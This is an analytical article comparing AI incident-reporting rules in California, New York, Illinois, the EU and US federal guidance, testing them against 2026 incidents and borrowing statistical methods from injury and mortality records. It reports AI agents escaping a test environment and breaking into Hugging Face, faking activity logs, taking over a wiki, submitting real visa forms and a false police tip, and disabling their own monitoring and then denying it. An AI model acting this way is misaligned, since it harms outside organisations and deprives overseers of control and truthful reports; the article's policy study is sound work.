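Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot get them through a records request. The office or the attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

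The legislature reasoned that reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good argument for withholding a step-by-step account of how a model got past its safeguards, but a weaker one for withholding the number of incidents or their general type.

Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The law does not separately require the office to publish the report.

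The annual report will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed. Staff must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so the total could depend partly on how much time they have. Anonymity is also difficult because so few companies train frontier models. If the office reviewed only one incident and described it in any detail, readers might guess whose model was involved, so the office may decide to say very little.

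Models could have caused serious trouble even if the total number of reports were zero, since the definition might have excluded it or developers might have failed to report it. Fischer and Presta judged in late November that no escape by an AI model had yet clearly met the definition.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced a wider definition of "safety incident". Under the earlier text, from the New York State Senate, an incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm did not have to occur.

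The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of critical safety incident almost word for word, including the exception for evaluations. According to WSGR Data Advisor, Illinois did the same in SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. All three states' definitions therefore exclude a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

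The deadlines differ more than the definitions. New York gives developers 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. The law does not define that word, so a company could argue that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating. The newer New York and Illinois laws keep California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, along with its limits.

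Developers in New York will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and those in Illinois will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both states exempt the reports from their public-records laws. New York's first anonymised summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. As in California, only large developers face a penalty for failing to report, but it can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

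Adding the three states' totals could count the same incident more than once. If a model injured someone, its developer might have to report the incident in all three states, and in Illinois to two recipients. Because the summaries are anonymous, outsiders may be unable to tell whether an incident counted in California is the same one counted in New York. Each state's officials also interpret the shared wording themselves, so they could disagree about an event.

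New York could expand its reporting requirements beyond the current definition without another vote in the legislature. Its new office can make rules and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. In Illinois, large developers must hire independent auditors from 2028 and publish redacted versions of the audit reports. The audits will cover whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

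### The European Union's "serious incidents"

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

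This definition is much wider than California's in most respects. Property damage far below $1 billion can qualify if it is serious, and a system that unlawfully discriminates against job applicants could qualify without physically hurting anyone. But every part of the definition requires an outcome. A model secretly disabling its developer's monitoring would not qualify on that basis alone, although it might under California's definition.

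Article 55 applies this definition to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days. It treats the reports as confidential and does not require the AI Office to publish a summary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the Act also does not require an independent outside investigation.

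The Act is less clear than California law about incidents before a model's release. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An incident during a test is harder to exclude once the model is on the market. A model that a developer uses only internally may never count as on the market, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

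Two non-binding EU documents fill some of the gaps. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights or the model itself copies them to an outside system. It asks for a first report within two days of a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of the other incidents it covers. Fischer and Presta write that the European Commission's guidelines also count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they stress that the guidelines aren't binding.

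A developer that signed the code would therefore be expected to report stolen weights within days, even if nobody was hurt. A developer that had not signed could argue that the theft was not a serious incident under the Act, because it led to none of the four outcomes. The two companies' incident totals would not be comparable, even under the same law.

Article 73 separately requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. The deadline is 15 days, shortened to 10 for a death and 2 for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider is usually the company that sells the finished system, so the developer of a model inside it may have no duty under this article.

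The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. For now, Article 55 is the more important rule for frontier models.

### The federal process that began in October 2026

After Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that companies had to disclose and remedy incidents. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

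The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a reporting system. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the participants did not discuss new laws or rules. The "mandatory" reporting therefore has political support but no statute comparable to California's.

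The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with a much wider definition than any state law's. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or use, and "may or may not affect an external party". The visa applications appear to fit this definition, as Hoefer (2026) argued in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, even though the department processed none of them.

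The guidance also calls for developers to track near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This use of the term is unusual because a control incident need not be harmful. An agent that breaks out of its test environment has caused an incident even if it harms nobody, while an attempt to break out that almost succeeds is a near miss.

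Still, the definition leaves developers with a lot of discretion. It covers only "significant" actions, and the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. In the meantime, they advise each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring. Two developers could both follow the guidance and report very different numbers of incidents because only one regards an unauthorised email as significant.

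The task force's system may count yet another set of events. It is meant to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards). The guidance does not treat a jailbreak as the primary cause of a control incident, because somebody instructed the model to misbehave. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a workshop report, covers attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse as well as unintended actions. It lists information sharing as an area for future work.

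Federal reporting could eventually replace some state reporting. All three state laws let a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as at least substantially equivalent to its own reporting rules. Illinois also requires that the federal rules mandate independent audits. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, but California and Illinois might not. California's annual total could then fall because developers were reporting to the federal government instead.

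### The reporting rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Harm required? | Testing and internal use | Deadline | Recipient | What the public will see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Covered, except deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for the 24-hour rule | Reports exempt from public-records law; anonymised annual summary due from January 2027 |
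| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Office in the Department of Financial Services; suitable authority for the 24-hour rule | Reports exempt; anonymised annual summary from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Emergency management agency and attorney general; suitable authority for the 24-hour rule | Reports exempt; anonymised annual summary by January 2029 |
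| EU AI Act, Article 55, in force | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations; the voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly exempt before release; purely internal use unclear | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No summary required |
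| EU AI Act, Article 73, high-risk rules postponed | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Yes, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Real-world testing covered | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority | No summary required |
| US federal guidance, voluntary | Control incident or near miss | No | Covered | No legal deadline; the task force says "immediately" | NIST, NSA and CISA; the task force's system is not yet finished | Companies encouraged to share information publicly |

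## Which AI incidents of 2026 crossed the reporting lines?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Over the following months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed other cases in which their models had entered outside systems or done things nobody had asked them to do. Few of these events clearly met any legal definition of a reportable incident, but most would qualify for a public database.

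### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it ran them with reduced safeguards in a test environment without direct internet access. Agents escaped, looked for answers to the test, and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack.

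Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. It told the public on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

There had been earlier signs. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. But the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the tests resumed.

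Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The evidence of what OpenAI knew in May therefore comes largely from OpenAI itself.

### Was it the lack of injury or the test setting?

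Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". KQED had said in July that no report was required because the break-in had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

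Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or catastrophic damage, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face caused neither. The test setting doesn't affect these three, because the exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth, deception. OpenAI would not have had to report a loss of control even if the agents had broken in during ordinary office work, as long as they hurt nobody.

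It is less clear whether the part of the definition about deception applies. The agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of the METR report. The exception for evaluations is a weak reason to exclude this, because the test was about hacking, not deception. It is weaker still for the messages in May, which began during training. It is harder to say whether any deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed. That sounds like an increased risk, though OpenAI could argue that the increase was not material. In the remark quoted, Snow did not explain which part of the definition he had applied.

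California's attorney general opened an investigation into the event, and on 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state's first annual summary of critical safety incidents could still show zero for that year, even though the state sued a developer over escaped agents.

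Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Its final text defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The definition did not require that anyone be hurt. Wiener is probably right that a report would have been more likely under SB 1047, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had increased. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

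Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached its thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### What OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful because the attack arguably led to none of the outcomes listed in the AI Act, although the European Commission's non-binding guidelines favour reporting.

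*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing out of its reach. That argument is stronger for the research model that was mainly responsible, which OpenAI never meant to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents using Sol also copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI's first announcement contrasted Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. The test setting may therefore matter more in Europe than in California.

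On 2 August, the AI Office gained powers to enforce these rules. It is also looking into Anthropic, one of whose models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, but do not establish that either company had to report anything.

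Another case shows how little outsiders can learn from the EU's confidential reports. In May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Reuters revealed this on 4 September and reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. Three days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed it before or after the Reuters story.

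OpenAI had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly. The incident would be in the AI Office's total if the office counted all the reports it received, but it might not be if the office counted only events that met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

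### Eight events under three definitions

The Hugging Face and German wiki incidents are two of the eight events in the table below. OpenAI was also responsible for a June breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

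Two of the events happened while outsiders were testing a company's model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab. In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test, says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

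Anthropic's own tests produced two more incidents. One involved the 20 visa applications. According to Hoefer, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form and submitted incomplete applications there.

In the other case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

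The last event took place inside OpenAI, which on 20 October described two recent cases of agents taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The classifications below are judgements based on the published facts, not official rulings. Snow's remark about Hugging Face is the only official view the table takes into account. The EU column applies the definition of a serious incident but ignores the research exemption, which might exclude several events.

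| Event | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | Doubtful: an official said no, but the faked logs might count as deception | Doubtful: no listed outcome is clear, but the guidelines include cybersecurity breaches | Yes: agents broke into a company and obtained private data |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | No: nobody died or suffered an injury | Doubtful: OpenAI filed a report, but any harm to property may not be serious | Yes: agents took over somebody else's website |
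| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | No: nobody died or suffered an injury | Doubtful: same as Hugging Face | Yes: an agent breached a government system |
| Three companies hacked in an outside lab's test (Google) | No: nobody died or suffered an injury | Doubtful: same as Hugging Face | Yes: the model broke into three companies |
| Malicious code in the UK institute's test (Anthropic) | No: the model deceived a stranger, not its developer, and caused no injury | No: no harm resulted | Doubtful: a near miss only if something other than the model prevented harm |
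| 20 visa forms (Anthropic) | No: nobody died or suffered an injury | No: the State Department processed none of them | Doubtful: incomplete forms may never have come close to causing harm |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | No: nobody died or suffered an injury | No: police did not investigate the tip | Yes: a near miss, because the police flagged the tip as spam |
| Weakened monitoring (OpenAI) | Doubtful: an agent misled its developer, but the added risk is unclear | No: none of the listed outcomes | No: no identifiable harm or near miss, so closer to an "issue" |
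| Total | 0 yes, 2 doubtful, 6 no | 0 yes, 4 doubtful, 4 no | 5 yes, 2 doubtful, 1 no |

The same eight events would therefore add between zero and two to California's total, between zero and four to the EU's, and between five and seven to the AI Incident Database. New York and Illinois would get the same result as California, because their laws copy its definition.

Nobody outside OpenAI felt any effect from the weakened monitoring, and the database's editors would probably leave it out. Yet it may be closer to California's definition than a break-in at three companies, because deception of the developer is the only category in SB 53 that doesn't require harm. The case for reporting it is far from certain. The agent made its false denial after weakening the monitoring, so OpenAI could argue that the agent did not use deception to get around the company's controls. OpenAI also said that the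 behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

If the Commission's guidelines were binding, the break-ins at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three companies would probably all count under the EU's rules, and the EU total would rise from zero to at least three.

Public databases can also differ on what counts as harm. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in its news monitor, mentions breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, another computing company. It states that "no direct harm has occurred yet" but that the event could plausibly lead to harm, which is the OECD's test for a hazard. The AI Incident Database's editors could reasonably decide that a break-in to a company's servers is already a harm to that company.

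### One attack or 700?

The table counts each row as one event, but other counts are possible. About 700 agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, taking more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The attack could therefore count as one incident, five affected services, 700 participants or 17,000 actions.

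The visa forms pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The model submitted one form in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). One could count these as one failure, two episodes or 20 submissions. The AI Incident Database would probably record at most one incident, with the other forms as variants. A count of unauthorised submissions would include 20 visa forms and one murder tip, although the tip could have done more damage if the police had believed it.

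OpenAI's list uses a broad unit, the "case". One case covers 27 summaries in which a model wrote itself unauthorised instructions, including to ignore messages from its developer. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that another covers files that models uploaded to public websites twice, in October 2025 and January 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) dates the earliest case to January. The two articles may have used different dates for the same case.

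The company published six cases on 16 September 2026, and by 16 October its list had 19. Most of the cases dated from May or June, so the longer list does not mean its models were misbehaving three times as often. A chart of the cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn instead of in late spring, when most of them occurred.

It is also hard to tell whether two lists contain the same event. In one case OpenAI added in October, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. The company did not name the government. Like the Medicare breach, the case dates from June and involves official health statistics. Someone combining OpenAI's list with news reports could count one event twice or mistakenly merge two separate ones.

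Another collection shows how much a total depends on what companies choose to publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. The collection includes every individual incident its compilers found in sufficient detail, except those from tests designed to elicit misbehaviour. The split is weak evidence that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models, because Anthropic may simply publish more detailed accounts.

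### What the companies choose to publish

OpenAI has the most explicit rule. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published with the six cases on 16 September, covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework is much broader than the legal definitions because it does not require anyone to have been harmed.

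Fried and Sabin report that any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. The company promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

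The slower track for cases involving others is understandable, since publishing too early could expose a weakness that the other organisation has not fixed. But the cases that matter most to outsiders can therefore take the longest to appear. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leaders if reviewers overrule them, but OpenAI still makes the final decision.

Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the police tip in one report on 9 October, along with several other "unintended" actions. Coverage of the report mentions no rule for choosing cases or deadline for publishing them. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public about Gemini's intrusions only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, nearly two months after they happened. If Google has a disclosure rule, it evidently allowed a delay of that length.

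Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that no industry-wide framework sets explicit disclosure standards. Until one does, a comparison between OpenAI's 19 cases and a rival's shorter list will reflect the companies' disclosure policies more than their models.

Voluntary disclosure also depends on a company's willingness to answer questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. According to Fortune, Ryan said the company refused to answer.

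### How long disclosure took

The table splits the delay in disclosing each of five events into the time before the developer noticed it and the time after. One of the five is another case from OpenAI's list, in which a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned |
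|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | From 10 July | 19–20 July, with earlier signs in late May | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| German wiki | May | Weeks before the news broke, according to Reuters | 4 September, from Reuters |
| Medicare portal | June | About a month before telling Australia in September | September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | Mid-October, from OpenAI |
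| False murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October, from Anthropic |

Anthropic took about ten weeks to find the murder tip, then told the police within another two weeks or so. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Even if the tip had been reportable, a 15-day deadline like California's would have made little difference, because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident.

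After the Medicare portal breach was discovered, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. A reporting deadline would have helped, but only under a law whose definition of a reportable incident included the breach.

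The Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge. OpenAI announced its role quickly, one day after making the connection, but a team had noticed unauthorised internet access about seven weeks before the security alert. If a law's reporting deadline had started then, OpenAI might have reported the problem before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Under a law that requires harm, however, the deadline would not have started then, because no outside company had yet suffered a comparable attack.

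In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of another AI company, who argued that the cost of complying could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that such safeguards might be necessary. Unlike a reporting deadline, a monitoring duty would at least address the weeks or months before a company notices an incident.

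Both companies have changed how they run tests. OpenAI now monitors all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for misbehaviour, and has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably. Closer monitoring should help the companies find more incidents, while the internet restrictions should reduce the number that affect outsiders. OpenAI's list could therefore grow in 2027 even as fewer of its agents break into other organisations.

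## How can records kept under different definitions be compared?

Someone will eventually want to know whether AI incidents became less common after developers tightened their testing in 2026. By then the records will span several changes of law, editorial rules and company policy. Statisticians have faced the same problem for decades in records of deaths and injuries, and some of their methods could work for AI.

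### Classify the same events twice

The most reliable method is double coding, which means classifying the same events under both definitions. The United States used it in 1999 when moving from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. The new revision had about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000 and changed the rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

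For *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (2001), Anderson, Miniño and colleagues took 1,852,671 death certificates from 1996 that were already coded under ICD–9 and coded them again under ICD–10. For each cause of death, they divided the ICD–10 count by the ICD–9 count to get the comparability ratio.

Blood poisoning (septicaemia), for example, went from 17,791 deaths under the old rules to 21,258 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.19. The final ratios in CDC's *Comparability ratio* include 1.58 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 for influenza and pneumonia. Fewer deaths are counted under pneumonia because the new rules more often treat it as a consequence of another illness on the certificate and count the death under that illness.

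Multiplying an old figure by the ratio adjusts it to the new definition. For example, if a state recorded 1,000 Alzheimer's deaths in 1998 and 1,700 in 1999, the apparent rise was 70%. Under the new revision, the 1998 figure would have been about 1,580, so the real rise was about 8%. If the state's recorded pneumonia deaths fell from 1,000 to 700 over the same year, there was no real fall, because the adjusted 1998 figure would also have been about 700.

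The ratio measures only the net effect. A ratio of 1 could mean that no deaths changed category, or that thousands moved in each direction. A national ratio may also be wrong for part of the population, and CDC warns against applying one to a single age group. For instance, the ratio for the pregnancy checkbox was much higher for older women than for younger ones.

Comparisons can also leave out difficult cases. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, often because they involved rare causes or needed careful judgement, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand when Anderson and colleagues published their preliminary results. Comparisons of AI incidents would have a similar problem, and the incidents that are hardest to classify, such as possible deception by a model, are also among the most important.

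Double coding requires a detailed record of each event. The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps the articles its entries are based on, and NHTSA still publishes its old crash reports, so researchers could reclassify the events in both. When the US military recalculated its 2002 baseline in 2009, it likewise needed its old accident records.

But records can only be reclassified under a definition no wider than the one used to collect them. Every death produces a certificate, however it is classified, whereas California may receive no report when an AI agent escapes and injures nobody. If the state widened its definition in 2027, it could not recalculate its 2026 total, because its files would not contain the necessary events.

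### Estimate the effect of a rule change from the trend

In January 2002 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, changed the rules on which injuries employers must record. Employers followed only the new rules that year, so nobody could compare figures for the same year under the old and new rules (Wiatrowski, 2004, *Occupational injury and illness*). Without records coded under both definitions, a researcher can fit a trend to the years before a change, extend it, and treat the gap between that trend and the later figures as the effect of the change.

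Friedman and Forst (2007), in *The impact of OSHA recordkeeping regulation changes on occupational injury and illness*, compared records kept under different rules in the government's annual survey of employers. Injuries and illnesses in the survey fell by 35.8% between 1992 and 2003. They used join-point regression, which fits a series of straight lines that meet where the trend changes. The annual decline was 0.5% before 1995, 3.1% from 1995 to 2000 and 8.3% from 2001 to 2003. The two changes in trend coincided with two changes in record-keeping rules.

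If the first trend had continued, the total would have fallen by 407,964. It actually fell by about 2.4 million, so they attributed the other 2 million, or 83% of the decline, to the rule changes.

That result depends heavily on the first trend, which comes from only three years of data. The totals were 6.80 million in 1992, 6.74 million in 1993 and 6.77 million in 1994. The share attributed to the rule changes would be about 71% if injuries would otherwise have fallen by 1% a year, and about 44% if they would have fallen by 2% a year.

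In a blog post about the study, Friedman (2007) explains that the 1995 change limited OSHA's access to employers' records and moved data collection to post and electronic transmission. This change, too, left the definition of an injury as it was. Employers may have become less careful about recording injuries as a result, but workplaces may also have become safer. About 47% of the total fall had happened by 2000, so the new definition of a recordable injury can explain at most the other 53%.

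Sources even disagree about which year's figures the second change first affected. Friedman and Forst say 2001, because employers submitted that year's figures in early 2002, after the new rules took effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the survey, treats 2001 as the last year under the old rules. The rate fell from 6.1 cases per 100 full-time workers in 2000 to 5.7 in 2001 and 5.3 in 2002, so the drop in the year the rules formally changed was about the same as the year before.

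Wiatrowski also points out that the new rules removed some minor wounds from the count, such as those that needed only a butterfly bandage, but added needle-stick injuries that needed no treatment. The rule changes may well have lowered the total, but 83% is not a reliable estimate of their effect.

Under-reporting alone would not prove that the decline was false. In an interview with Paduda (2018), the researcher John Ruser said that what matters for a trend is whether under-reporting has grown, and that there was little direct research on this.

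If a new definition removes a tenth of injuries from the record, the total should drop once and then follow its old trend, rather than bend. A better model therefore allows for a sudden step as well as a change of slope. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* used such a model for Türkiye, where the recorded injury rate was 627 per 100,000 in 2012, and estimated an immediate increase of 584 after the new law.

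Better reporting probably explains much of that step, since workplaces are unlikely to have become almost twice as dangerous so quickly. The drop of 551 in the model at the start of the pandemic is harder to explain, because the pandemic changed both how people worked and how they reported injuries. The regression can measure the size of a step but can't identify its cause.

This method needs many observations on both sides of a change and few other disruptions. NHTSA's monthly crash reports are the most promising AI data, with about four years before the June 2025 amendment. AIID's yearly totals provide far fewer points, and a new generation of models could easily be released in the same year as a new editorial rule.

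### Follow events that every definition includes

Another way to compare periods is to track only events that any definition would include, usually deaths. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted workplace deaths in a separate programme since 1992, so a change in which minor injuries must be recorded does not affect that count.

A trend in deaths is detectable only if there are enough of them. Chance typically moves a count by about its square root, which is 10 (10%) for a count of 100 but 2 (50%) for a count of 4.

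Mengesha and colleagues found one individual self-harm case for 2024 and three for 2025 in the OECD's news monitor, AIM. These are too few to show that the risk rose, because if it had been the same in both years, at least three of the four cases would still have fallen in 2025 about 31% of the time.

Counting deaths would also miss many AI harms, such as discrimination in hiring. Waymo's matched benchmarks for automated vehicles can use airbag deployments instead. A possible equivalent for AI agents is confirmed access to another organisation's systems, although somebody would still have to notice and disclose it.

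### Estimate what two lists both missed

If two lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap can provide an estimate of how many events neither list contains. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. The formula is:

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of events on each list, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 are in both. The first database contains 60 of the second's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total must be 500. The two databases hold 290 different incidents, so about 210 would be in neither.

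The calculation assumes that being in one database makes an incident no more or less likely to be in the other. Suppose instead that both databases rely on news reports, and only 250 of the 500 incidents reached the news. The first would contain 80% of the publicised incidents and the second 60%, so about 120 would be in both. The formula would give 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250, half the true total. If the databases tended to cover different incidents, or researchers failed to recognise matching entries, the estimate would be too high.

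Kenneth Rosenman and his colleagues applied the method to workplace injuries and illnesses in Michigan. According to a passage quoted in a comment under Friedman's post, they calculated that the national system left out 61% of cases, or up to 68% once they allowed for cases missing from all their sources.

Nobody appears to have published a similar estimate for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged AIID, AIM and the AIAAIC repository into one list of 9,001 incidents, but did so to study what companies tell investors. The three databases would be a poor basis for an overlap estimate anyway, because all of them depend heavily on news, and because a paper in *Kaleidoscope Academic Conference Proceedings 2024* (2024) appears to list AIAAIC as a contributor of 25 reports to AIID.

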